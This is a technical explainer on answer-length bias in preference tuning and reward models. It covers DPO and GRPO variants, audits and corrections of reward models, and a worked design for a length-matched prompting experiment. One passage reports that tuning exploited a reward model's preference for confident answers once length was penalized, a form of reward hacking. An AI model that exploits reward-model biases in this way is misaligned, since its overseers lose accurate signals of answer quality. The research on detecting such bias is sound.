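Tuning can lengthen answers by far more than the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers in the data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens in one and 37.9 in the other, 5% and 8% more than the rejected ones. The tuned models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Models trained with a smaller *b* wrote longer answers, as the idealized formula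 predicts.

Park and colleagues suspect that the implicit reward goes wrong on answers unlike those in the dataset. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the tuned model's answers.

Part of that second result probably comes from the measure itself. When a model generates its own answer, each token is on average at least as probable under the tuned model as under the starting one, so the implicit reward tends to grow with every token. We would expect some correlation between implicit reward and length in any model that tuning has changed, even one with no preference for long answers.

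Their remedy, called R-DPO, adds a length term inside the loss:

*α* × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer).

When the preferred answer is longer, this term already accounts for some of the preference, so the model has less to learn from the pair. The length term in AlpacaEval's regression works similarly. R-DPO kept the average answer length close to the starting model's. At the same average length, its answers also won more often than those from ordinary DPO with a large *b*, by close to 20% on one dataset and 15% on the other.

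Liu, Bai and colleagues compared several such methods on six models. Their own method, LD-DPO, gives less weight to the tokens in the longer answer that exceed the shorter answer's length. SimPO divides each answer's log probability by the number of tokens in the answer. The table shows the average number of tokens per answer on AlpacaEval's prompts.

| Starting model | Before tuning | DPO | SimPO | R-DPO | LD-DPO |
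|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 246 | 198 | 208 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 471 | 461 | 449 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 194 | 155 | 144 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | 374 | 318 | 308 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 181 | 168 | 155 |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | 430 | 365 | 356 |

DPO lengthened the answers of all six models, by 8% to 41%. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's but still longer than before tuning, so SimPO's averaging over tokens doesn't remove the whole effect. This fits the view that the preference data also contribute. LD-DPO's answers were shorter than the starting model's in every case and had the highest length-controlled win rates. But the researchers tried ten strengths of LD-DPO, their own method, and report only one for R-DPO and SimPO, which gives LD-DPO an advantage.

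A correction can also go too far, as *BA-DPO* (2026) found when it compared methods on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but the tuned models then favored the shorter answer in pairs that differed in length. The paper's own method removed 45% to 51% and left little preference for shorter or longer answers. SamPO, also meant to reduce length bias, made the answers longer than DPO did. On the larger of the two models, the judge ranked the methods in order of answer length, so its scores don't show which method gave the best answers.

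DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), DPO shortened the average answer from 1,254 to 921 tokens for one starting model and from 580 to 533 for another, while win rates rose considerably. Even in the experiments by Liu, Bai and colleagues, DPO shortened the Qwen2 instruct model's answers to a second set of questions from 359 to 321 tokens. Whether answers get longer or shorter depends on the data, the starting model and the prompts, so a researcher can't tell just from knowing that DPO was used.

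### Length in the training of reasoning models

Training for mathematics and similar tasks often uses a program that checks whether the final answer is correct, so the reward doesn't reflect anyone's preference for length. Outputs can still get longer, as they did steadily while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was learning to reason this way. Many researchers took this growth as a sign of better reasoning.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace some of the growth to the training formula, known as GRPO. The model writes a group of outputs for each question, and each output gets an *advantage*:

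advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A positive advantage makes the output's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO also divides by the number of tokens in the output. Suppose that a group contains two correct and two wrong outputs:

| Output | Tokens | Advantage | Push per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | +1 | +0.0100 |
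| Correct, long | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong, long | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 |

Each token in the short output gets four times the reward of a token in the long one when both outputs are correct, and four times the penalty when both are wrong. The model therefore learns to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

Which tendency is stronger depends on how often the model succeeds. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions make outputs longer because they produce more wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the opposite effect in a related method, GSPO, which discards more of the updates in a way that leaves correct outputs dominant. Outputs therefore tend to get shorter during training.

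The measured effects fit this account, though some are weak. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), models that learned from both correct and incorrect outputs wrote more than models that learned from correct ones alone. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO left correct answers to school mathematics problems at about 212 tokens and lengthened wrong ones from 281 to 295. That test used only 100 problems, and few of the answers were probably wrong, so the increase could be due to chance. The wrong answers were already longer before training, presumably because harder problems take more steps. A length gap between correct and wrong outputs after training is therefore evidence of the bias only if we know the gap before training.

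Liu, Chen and colleagues removed both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. They report that this stopped wrong outputs from getting progressively longer without hurting performance. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes another method, DAPO, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in a group counts equally.

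These experiments measure the whole output, including the reasoning, so they don't show whether the visible reply to an ordinary request gets longer. But dividing by answer length may also affect chatbots. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked several popular open-source versions of PPO, the algorithm Singhal and colleagues used, and found that all of them divided by length although the original formula doesn't. Some of the growth in answer length in preference-tuning experiments could therefore come from the code rather than the reward model. The harmlessness experiment counts against this as the main cause, since Singhal and colleagues used PPO there too and the answers didn't get longer.

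## Audits and repairs of length bias in reward models

A reward model can score any answer to any prompt, so researchers can check it for length bias before they tune a chatbot with it. They can also adjust its scores without collecting new preference data.

### An audit of five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues audit five reward models. Three are from a 2025 Skywork series and one is from the research institute AllenAI. All four did well on benchmarks. The fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa.

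The main test uses one correct and one wrong solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems, both chosen from many that Llama 3.1 8B wrote. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184, so length hardly helps to tell them apart. The same model then rewrote each correct solution with more explanation, which raised the average to 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the concise and verbose versions of the correct solution to the wrong one equally often. The table shows how often each reward model preferred each version to the wrong solution, in percent, before and after a correction described below.

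| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa does no better than guessing when the solutions are about equally long, but usually picks the correct one when it is much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias and favor shorter solutions. Their developers chose training data meant to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. The rewriting may also have contributed, because any errors Llama introduced into the long versions would lower these figures.

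### Removing length from the model's internal activity

The last layer of a reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, *h*, from which the model calculates the reward. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for the verbose solutions, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *p*, that separates long solutions from short ones, which researchers call a *probe*. The correction removes whatever part of *h* lies along it:

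corrected *h* = *h* − (*p* · *h*) × *p*.

With lists of only two numbers, if *p* is (1, 0) and *h* is (3, 4), the corrected list is (0, 4).

On the mathematics test, the correction cut AllenAI's gap between concise and verbose solutions from 25.0 points to 6.4. It also closed DeBERTa's gap, but left that model with little ability to recognise correct answers, as it picked the correct solution less than half the time in either version.

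The researchers also measured the rank correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of varied prompts. This correlation is 1 if every longer answer gets a higher reward, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. The correction lowered it from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa but *raised* it from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI. For Skywork Llama it went from 0.267 to 0.305, which the paper doesn't count as a significant change. (The confidence interval printed for 0.305 doesn't contain that number, so there is a misprint somewhere.)

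The increase for AllenAI makes sense because the probe came from mathematics problems, on which this model gave long solutions too little reward. Removing that tendency also raises the reward for long answers to other prompts, including those on RewardBench 2, where longer answers already scored higher. Fein and colleagues see this as undoing an overcorrection. But AllenAI's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, so there is no sign that the long answers there deserved the extra reward. The fall is within the 5-point margin the researchers had set for calling a correction harmless, though that margin is generous.

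### Correlations across prompts and within them

The RewardBench 2 correlations pool answers to different prompts, which makes them hard to interpret. A reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by several of the same researchers, points out that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt would leave all these comparisons unchanged. So when answers to different prompts get different rewards, the difference may mean nothing.

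Suppose a reward model scores two answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Shorter answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 words, reward 1.2 | 200 words, reward 1.0 |
| Request for an essay | 800 words, reward 3.2 | 900 words, reward 3.0 |

Across all four answers, reward rises strongly with length. Within each prompt, however, the shorter answer wins, and tuning depends on that comparison.

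Something like this may be true of the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and calculated the correlation separately for each prompt. The average was −0.061, compared with 0.369 on RewardBench 2. The prompts and the type of correlation differ too, so pooling may explain only part of the gap.

### Subtracting the average reward at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores without looking inside the reward model. They assume that each reward is the sum of a part that reflects quality and a part that depends only on length. The procedure is:

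1. Collect a large set of answers with their lengths and rewards.
2. For each length, take the answers closest to it and fit a line through their rewards, giving nearby lengths more weight.
3. Repeat the fit with less weight on answers far from the line, so that a few unusual rewards don't distort it.
4. Subtract the line's value at that length from the reward.

For example, a 1,200-character answer might have a reward of 2.0 and a 400-character answer a reward of 1.5. If the fitted rewards at these lengths are 1.6 and 0.8, subtracting them gives corrected rewards of 0.4 and 0.7, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

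Huang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark above, estimating the lines from the benchmark's own 5,970 answers. The average accuracy of 33 reward models rose by 3.11 points. According to the text of the results, this gain was for a variant that subtracts a small fixed penalty per character before the local regression. It made four models worse, by about a point at most. The average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.293 to 0.023.

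The researchers then used corrected rewards to choose preferred and rejected answers for DPO. The table shows the average answer length in characters.

| Chatbot and reward model | Before tuning | Original reward | Fixed penalty | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 1,967 | 2,438 | 1,996 | 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 | 1,798 |
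| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 1,521 | 2,106 | 1,426 | 1,780 |

Local regression also raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 points over the original reward. The fixed penalty achieved between 40% and nearly 90% of that gain, so a simple method can provide much of the benefit.

With the local regression correction, tuning with the same two reward models and the same procedure made Llama's answers about 5% shorter and Gemma's 17% to 18% longer. DPO may lengthen answers by itself, or the correction may have left a preference for longer answers within individual prompts.

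The four-answer example shows why the correction can miss such preferences, or create new ones. A straight line through those answers rises by about 0.28 per 100 words. Subtracting it widens the shorter answer's lead within each prompt from 0.2 to about 0.48, even though the pooled relation is now flat. Fein and colleagues report a similar pattern on the AlpacaEval prompts. There, Huang and colleagues' method cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the correlations within prompts were:

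| Reward model | Original | Probe | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 |

Local regression gave all four newer models a preference for shorter answers, and in three cases it was stronger than their original preference. The probe did better here, but it had the advantage of being designed to capture differences within prompts. For this test, the researchers built it from the longest and shortest answers to each of 293 other prompts.

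The probe's effect on the quality of the chosen answers is less impressive. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the probe raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. On AlpacaEval, the corrected AllenAI model's choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with its original choices, after adjustment for length.

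### Learning a curve and training against it

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, retrain the reward model instead of adjusting its scores. They first train an ordinary one, which picks up a length bias. A second, much smaller network then tries to predict the rewards from length alone. Because it sees nothing else, it learns the average relation between the two, which can be curved. In the final stage, the two networks take turns training, eight steps at a time. The reward model minimizes

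usual preference loss + |correlation between its rewards and the small network's predictions|,

and the small network then updates its curve to catch any relation that remains.

The learned curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct short answers too little or long ones too much.

The researchers tested the method on conversations in which the preferred answer was the longer one 58% of the time. A model that always picked the longer answer would be right in 58% of all pairs, but in none of the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

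| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 70.14 | 80.72 | 56.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, bias fitting | 69.75 | 73.60 | 65.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 66.42 | 80.86 | 47.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B, bias fitting | 67.34 | 69.07 | 66.38 |

Total accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on the two kinds of pair became much more equal. Reporting only total accuracy would have hidden both the bias and its repair.

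Zhao, Cai and colleagues then had each reward model relabel 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. Compared with the ordinary reward model's labels, the corrected labels cut the average answer from 254 to 174 tokens for Qwen and from 267 to 189 for Gemma, and raised length-controlled win rates by 3.6 and 2.1 points. A fixed length penalty shortened answers much less, to averages of 227 and 250 tokens.

### Should reward be independent of length?

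Both repairs are meant to make reward unrelated to length, which is right only if quality is also unrelated to length. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the expected difference in true quality between answers of any two lengths is zero.

Shen and colleagues argue for a similar target. They plotted 4,000 answers, found that reward rose strongly with length, and wrote that this "contradicts human intent", since length alone shouldn't determine how helpful an answer is. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously mistake a long answer for a thorough one. If so, even a preference shared by most annotators could be wrong. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) similarly points out that the longer answers people choose aren't necessarily better.

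But Hu and colleagues argue that longer answers tend to contain more information. If so, good answers may be longer on average even if nobody cares about length itself. In their paper's limitations, Zhao, Cai and colleagues question whether the correlation between length and reward should be zero, since people often prefer detail and sometimes ask for it.

How much this matters depends on the data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length alone predicted people's choices poorly. That suggests the correct relation between length and preference is weak in such data, but not that it is zero.

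Suppose that doubling an answer's length usually adds detail worth 0.2 points of reward, and that the reward model adds another 0.3 for length alone. Reward then rises by 0.5 per doubling, and both repairs would count all of it as bias to remove. Huang and colleagues offer a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated bias, and 60% would be right here. Finding that figure requires evidence about quality from outside the scores, because a model with 0.5 points of pure length bias would show the same rise per doubling.

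Fein and colleagues require only that extra length not change the reward when correctness stays the same, which is a narrower target than making rewards unrelated to length in general. This requirement is easier to defend for mathematics, where a short solution can be complete, than for advice, where the user may need the added explanation.

### Changing length while holding other things fixed

A *counterfactual* test compares an answer with a version of the same answer that differs only in length. The mathematics test comes close, since both solutions reach the same result. But the instructions for the longer version also asked for more explanation and context, so the content changed. Repeating the text, as Hu and colleagues did to test judge models, would make the answer worse to read. A better test might use a longer version that states the same facts in longer sentences, with people checking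 that nothing was added or lost.

*CoLD* (2025) addresses length bias in reward models that score the steps of a mathematical solution. A second model learns the part of the score that depends on length, and the method subtracts that part when scoring new solutions. This estimates the counterfactual score without rewriting the solution, but it works only if the second model has separated length from content correctly.

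Length that the user asked for needs a different test, which keeps the answers the same and changes the request. Suppose a reward model scores a 500-word answer 0.8 points higher than a 150-word one when the user gives no length, and 1.5 points higher when the user asks for about 500 words. The model should keep the 0.7 points that come from the request, but the other 0.8 could be bias.

A correction based only on answer length treats both kinds of request the same. If the calibration data contained them equally often, the long answer's average lead would be 1.15 points. Subtracting that would leave the long answer 0.35 points ahead when the user asked for it, but 0.35 points behind when the user gave no length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues describe another method, ALBM, that analyses the prompt and weights the reward accordingly. It could in principle treat requested length differently, and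 the test with changed requests would show whether it does.

### What an audit reveals about the tuned chatbot

An audit is most informative when it compares several answers to the same prompt, all sampled from the chatbot that the researcher plans to tune. Shapira and colleagues' result implies that the covariance of reward with log length in such a sample predicts how length will start to change under tuning. The prediction becomes less reliable as tuning continues, because the chatbot produces answers unlike those in the audit.

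*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that improving a fixed set of test answers can't solve this problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and audit results. Only the chatbot before tuning differs. In the first case, the correction works as intended. In the second, the answers improve but a different bias changes too. In the third, tuning exploits a different bias and the answers don't improve. In the fourth, the correction makes the answers worse. Even knowing the true quality of every audited answer wouldn't distinguish the cases. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

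The researchers also demonstrate the problem in practice. They tuned Llama 3.2 3B with the Skywork Llama reward model and subtracted either 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four training runs for each. Between no penalty and the largest one:

- the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens;
- accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change;
- accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer, fell from 56% to 41%;
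- the confidence that the model expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84, although it had become a worse guide to which answers were correct.

Tuning without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that tuning exploited a preference for confident answers once length no longer raised the reward. Alternatively, shorter answers may have had less room to express doubts and work out the facts. In either case, measuring only length would have made the penalty look successful. This reward model had also preferred concise solutions in the mathematics test, so it may not have needed such a penalty.

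Other features of an answer can tend to vary with its length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) therefore measures paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the prompt as well as length. Agreement with the user may also vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length might favor them. In the Llama experiment, however, the length penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in to the user.

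Benchmark accuracy is an even less reliable guide to the tuned chatbot's quality. Accuracy depends only on which answer the reward model scores higher, while tuning also depends on the size of the gap. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the weakest chatbot.

They recommend testing a corrected reward model on at least two different chatbots, either by tuning them briefly with it or by having it choose among many of their answers. They also recommend reporting changes in the answers' length, confidence, agreement with the user and correctness. None of the 30 published works on reducing bias that they surveyed reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

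## Designing a length-matched comparison step by step

Some people tell a chatbot that a task matters to them, hoping for a more thorough answer. This section works through an invented study of whether doing so makes the answer longer, from the first decision to the final write-up.

### Stating the effect

The researcher first writes down the exact effect to measure. Here it is the percentage change in the visible reply's word count when the user calls the task important instead of making a trivial remark of the same length. The requests are everyday chat questions. The smallest change worth detecting is 5%, or 15 words in a 300-word answer.

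Under this definition, any detail the model adds because the task seems important is part of the effect, so the analysis shouldn't adjust for it. The main control has to be as long as the prompt under test, so it can't be the plain request.

### Writing the prompts

The study needs several hundred requests. For one of them, the five arms look like this:

| Arm | Prompt | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | What should I check before I buy a used bicycle? | 10 |
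| Importance | This is very important to me, and I have been thinking about it all week. What should I check before I buy a used bicycle? | 25 |
| Keyboard placebo | This is a question from me, and I am typing it here on my keyboard. What should I check before I buy a used bicycle? | 25 |
| Radio placebo | The window is open here, and I can hear the radio in the next room. What should I check before I buy a used bicycle? | 25 |
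| Reworded request | I am now planning to buy a used bicycle, and my question is what I should check on the bicycle before I actually buy it. | 25 |

The keyboard placebo is the main control. It has nearly the same grammar as the importance sentence and also refers to the request, but it gives no reason to care about the answer. It is slightly odd, though, and that might affect a model's answer. The radio placebo is a more natural remark on an unrelated subject, so a result that holds against both is less likely to depend on a quirk of either.

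The reworded request has no opening remark, so comparing it with the two placebos would show whether both affected answers by distracting the model with small talk. Its weakness is that the extra words are spread through the request, whereas the other long prompts put them at the start. Comparison with the plain request shows what a user would gain in practice by adding the importance sentence. A short importance prompt would complete the four-arm design, but this study omits it to reduce the number of model calls.

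Controls that seem neutral can still contain hints about length. "I am typing this on my phone" may suggest that the user wants a short answer, and "This is my first question" suggests that more questions will follow. "I have a free afternoon" could suggest that the user wants a long answer.

To avoid relying on one wording, the researcher could write five importance sentences, each with its own matched placebos, and use each set for a fifth of the requests. Anyone who tries many sentences and keeps the most effective one needs new requests to test it on. In their study of persuasion, Labruna and colleagues chose the prompt wording for each model using 710 pairs of replies and tested it on 807 others.

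### Matching and checking the prompts

The table gives lengths in words, but the researcher matches the prompts in tokens, running each one through the tested model's tokenizer and editing the controls until the counts agree. If the keyboard placebo is one token too long, dropping "here" may fix it. A difference of five tokens, the limit in the politeness study, would be too large because the added sentence is only about 15 words long. With several models, the researcher may need slightly different controls for each, or may accept and report a difference of a token or two.

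Many open models come with a *chat template*, code that turns the user's message into the model's input and often inserts a system prompt. The system prompt should be included when counting the prompt's length. Every arm must use the same template and the same request for a particular format, such as a list, if there is one. The example doesn't request a format because a fixed format could limit how much the answer can grow.

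Next, people who don't know the study's purpose read the prompts in random order. They say whether each writer seems to want a short, medium or long answer, and how much the writer seems to care about it. If they think the keyboard placebo calls for a shorter answer than the plain request, the researcher rewrites the placebo.

This check is worthwhile because models can respond strongly to cues about length. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o wrote about 326 words when prompted for 1,000, and 988 after a further prompt for detail. That is an increase of about 200%, so a hint with a fortieth of the effect would produce a change as large as the 5% this study is looking for.

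Readers may well say that the importance prompt calls for a longer answer. This is acceptable, because that cue may be how the importance sentence affects the chatbot's answers. Only the control prompts need to be free of such cues.

### Running the experiment

The researcher sends every prompt through the same API to the same dated version of the model, with the same system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting. Each call starts a new conversation. The output cap should be far above the usual answer length, perhaps 4,000 tokens for answers of about 300 words.

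An easily overlooked difference between prompts is the date, which many chat templates insert into the system prompt, so the same request becomes a different prompt the next day. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six open models on four benchmarks under nine dates from 2024 to 2026. They kept everything else the same and always took the most probable token. Switching from one date to another changed answer length by an average of 5% for one Mistral model and 27% for SmolLM3, with the other four models in between.

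These averages show that a trivial edit can produce a different answer, which is a good reason not to rely on one answer per prompt at temperature zero. They don't show that any date makes answers longer overall, because they ignore the direction of the change.

None of the eleven evaluation packages that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default, so the researcher has to set and record it. A researcher who hosts the model should also mix the arms within each batch of requests. Changing the batch size from 32 to 8 switched about 4% of answers between correct and incorrect, as many as changing the date by one day did.

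A commercial service may change in ways the researcher can't see. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score rose and fell in daily and weekly rhythms, which they calculate account for about 20% of the variance in the series.

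The true share may be smaller. The six waves they report have amplitudes of about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1 and together contribute a variance of about 0.0007. Chance variation in averages of ten scores would contribute about 0.0068, nearly ten times as much. They also measured scores rather than length. Still, running all the importance prompts in the morning and all the placebos at night would be an unnecessary risk.

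In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations, *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that replies were about 4% shorter when its measure of congestion was one standard deviation higher. Users' messages were shorter too, so people may have been asking for different things at busy times. Comparing conversations from the same clock hour reduced the gap in reply length to less than 1%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

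For each request, the researcher puts all the calls in random order and sends them close together. With five arms and five answers per arm, that is 25 calls.

### Refusals, empty replies and truncated answers

A small difference in refusals can hide the effect. Suppose refusals are 30 words long, ordinary answers are 300, and the importance prompt gets two more refusals per hundred calls. The analysis uses log length, so each refusal lowers the value for that call by ln(10) ≈ 2.3. Two extra refusals per hundred calls lower the average by 0.046, or about 4.5% in length, which would almost cancel a true increase of 5%.

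The researcher should count refusals in every arm and keep them in the main analysis, since they are part of what users get. Repeating the analysis without them shows how much they affect the results. If more than about 1% of the answers in any arm reach the cap, raising the cap and rerunning those requests in all arms is better than dropping the long answers.

Reasoning models can also run out of tokens before they begin the visible reply. In experiments by Zahran and colleagues, gpt-oss-20B failed to reach a final answer on 28 of 96 instruction-following prompts. An empty reply has a length of zero, which has no logarithm, so the researcher needs a rule for handling empty replies before looking at the results. One option is to report them separately and leave them out of the length calculation. However, the comparison becomes unreliable if one arm has many more empty replies than another.

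### Comparing the lengths

Answer length varies widely between tasks. Data on output length from the research organisation Epoch AI show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 2.4 times as much on competition mathematics problems as on graduate-level science questions. The analysis therefore compares answers within each task and works with ratios:

*d* = average ln(words) with importance − average ln(words) with the keyboard placebo.

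Suppose importance lengthens one answer from 40 to 44 words and shortens another from 800 to 760. The average change in words is −18, and the long answer accounts for nearly all of it. The log ratios are ln(44/40) = +0.095 and ln(760/800) = −0.051. They average +0.022, or answers that are 2.2% longer. Averaging log ratios gives each task the same weight, however long its answers are.

Logarithms also reduce the influence of a few very long answers. Those answers may matter to someone who pays by the token, so the write-up should give the average word count too.

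Once the researcher has one *d* for each task, the estimated effect is their average, and its standard error is

standard deviation of *d* / √(number of tasks).

This treats each task as an independent piece of evidence. Twenty answers to the bicycle question give a precise estimate for that question, but they are little evidence of whether importance has the same effect on requests for recipes or travel advice. With 170 tasks and 20 answers per arm, the figures assumed in the next part give a standard error of about 0.015. Counting only the chance variation between answers would give 0.010, which is too small.

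A permutation test gives a *p*-value without assuming that lengths follow a normal distribution. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* describes one that pools the answers to two prompts, shuffles them between the prompts many times, and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The *p*-value is

(1 + number of shuffles with a difference that large) / (1 + number of shuffles).

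In a study with many tasks, the researcher should swap the two arms for a whole task at once, which reverses the sign of that task's *d*. This keeps the variation between tasks in the calculation. If 12 of 9,999 shuffles produce an average *d* at least as large in absolute value as the real one, *p* is (12 + 1)/(9,999 + 1) = 0.0013.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A large *p*-value doesn't show that importance has no effect, because a small or noisy study will often miss a real one. To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the researcher needs an *equivalence test*, which requires choosing in advance a margin within which differences are too small to matter. Here the margin is a ratio between 1/1.05 and 1.05, or ±0.049 in natural logarithms. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, the researcher can reject, at the 5% level, effects as large as the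 margin in either direction.

Suppose the estimated effect in a study of 382 tasks is +1%, with a standard error of 0.015. The 90% interval runs from about −1.5% to +3.5%, so the researcher can report that any effect is smaller than 5%. With only 40 tasks, the same estimate would have an interval from about −6% to +9%, so the researcher could neither show an effect nor rule out one larger than 5%.

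### How many tasks and samples

The number of tasks depends on the following quantities:

- *δ* is the smallest effect worth detecting, ln(1.05) = 0.0488.
- *σ* is the standard deviation of log length among answers to the same prompt, assumed to be 0.4. About two thirds of answers would then be between 0.67 and 1.5 times the typical length.
- *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effect across tasks, assumed to be 0.15.
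- *k* is the number of answers per arm for each task.

For a given task, *d* varies with a variance of 2*σ*²/*k* because of chance, and *τ*² because the true effect differs between tasks. The required number of tasks is

*N* = (1.960 + 1.282)² × (2*σ*²/*k* + *τ*²) / *δ*².

The 1.960 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 1.282 is for 90% *power*, meaning a 90% chance of getting a significant result if the true average effect is 5%. With five answers per arm, this gives

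*N* = 10.507 × (0.064 + 0.0225) / 0.00238 ≈ 382.

| Answers per arm | Tasks needed | Calls for two arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,512 | 3,024 |
| 5 | 382 | 3,820 |
| 10 | 241 | 4,820 |
| 20 | 170 | 6,800 |

Going from 5 to 20 answers per arm cuts the number of tasks needed by more than half but nearly doubles the number of calls. Extra answers shrink only the first term in the brackets, while extra tasks reduce the influence of both. Even with unlimited answers to each prompt, the study would need about 100 tasks because of *τ*.

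Collecting one answer per arm takes the fewest calls, but someone would have to write and check 1,512 sets of prompts, and the researcher couldn't separate chance variation from differences between tasks. Five answers per arm is a reasonable compromise. The five arms then need 9,550 calls in total, and the study has about an 89% chance of passing the equivalence test if importance has no effect.

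The values of *σ* and *τ* are guesses until a pilot study estimates them. The spread of answers to the same prompt gives *σ*, and subtracting 2*σ*²/*k* from the variance of *d* across tasks gives *τ*². A pilot of 30 tasks will estimate *τ* only roughly, so it is worth also calculating the sample size with a higher value. If *τ* were 0.3 instead of 0.15, the study would need 680 tasks.

### The winter break test

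A December 2023 experiment shows the risk of collecting many answers to only one task. ChatGPT users had complained that it was getting lazy, and some suggested that it had learned from people to slow down before the holidays. Rob Lynch, a product manager, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding request many times, with a system prompt that gave the month as either May or December.

Programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog the results of a test whose prompts apparently differed only in the month. Completions averaged 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 in each group and *p* < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* gives the unit as characters. Because only the month seems to have changed, prompt length can't plausibly explain the gap.

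The same summary reports that another user repeated the test with 80 answers per month and got *p* ≈ 0.089. It doesn't name this user or give the two averages. To judge how much the failure to replicate means, we can work out the spread of the lengths from Lynch's own figures. If we treat his *p*-value as exact, it corresponds to a gap of about 5.17 standard errors, so one standard error is 212 / 5.17 ≈ 41 characters. Assuming that both months had the same spread, the standard deviation is

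41 / √(2 / 477) ≈ 633 characters.

With 80 answers per month, the standard error would be 633 × √(2 / 80) ≈ 100 characters, and only a gap of more than about 196 characters would be significant. If the true gap were 212, the replication would have had about 56% power, so it could easily have missed a real effect and is weak evidence against Lynch's result. With the same spread, *p* = 0.089 corresponds to a gap of about 170 characters, which is close to Lynch's, though the summary doesn't include its direction. A replication with 90% power would have needed about 188 answers per month.

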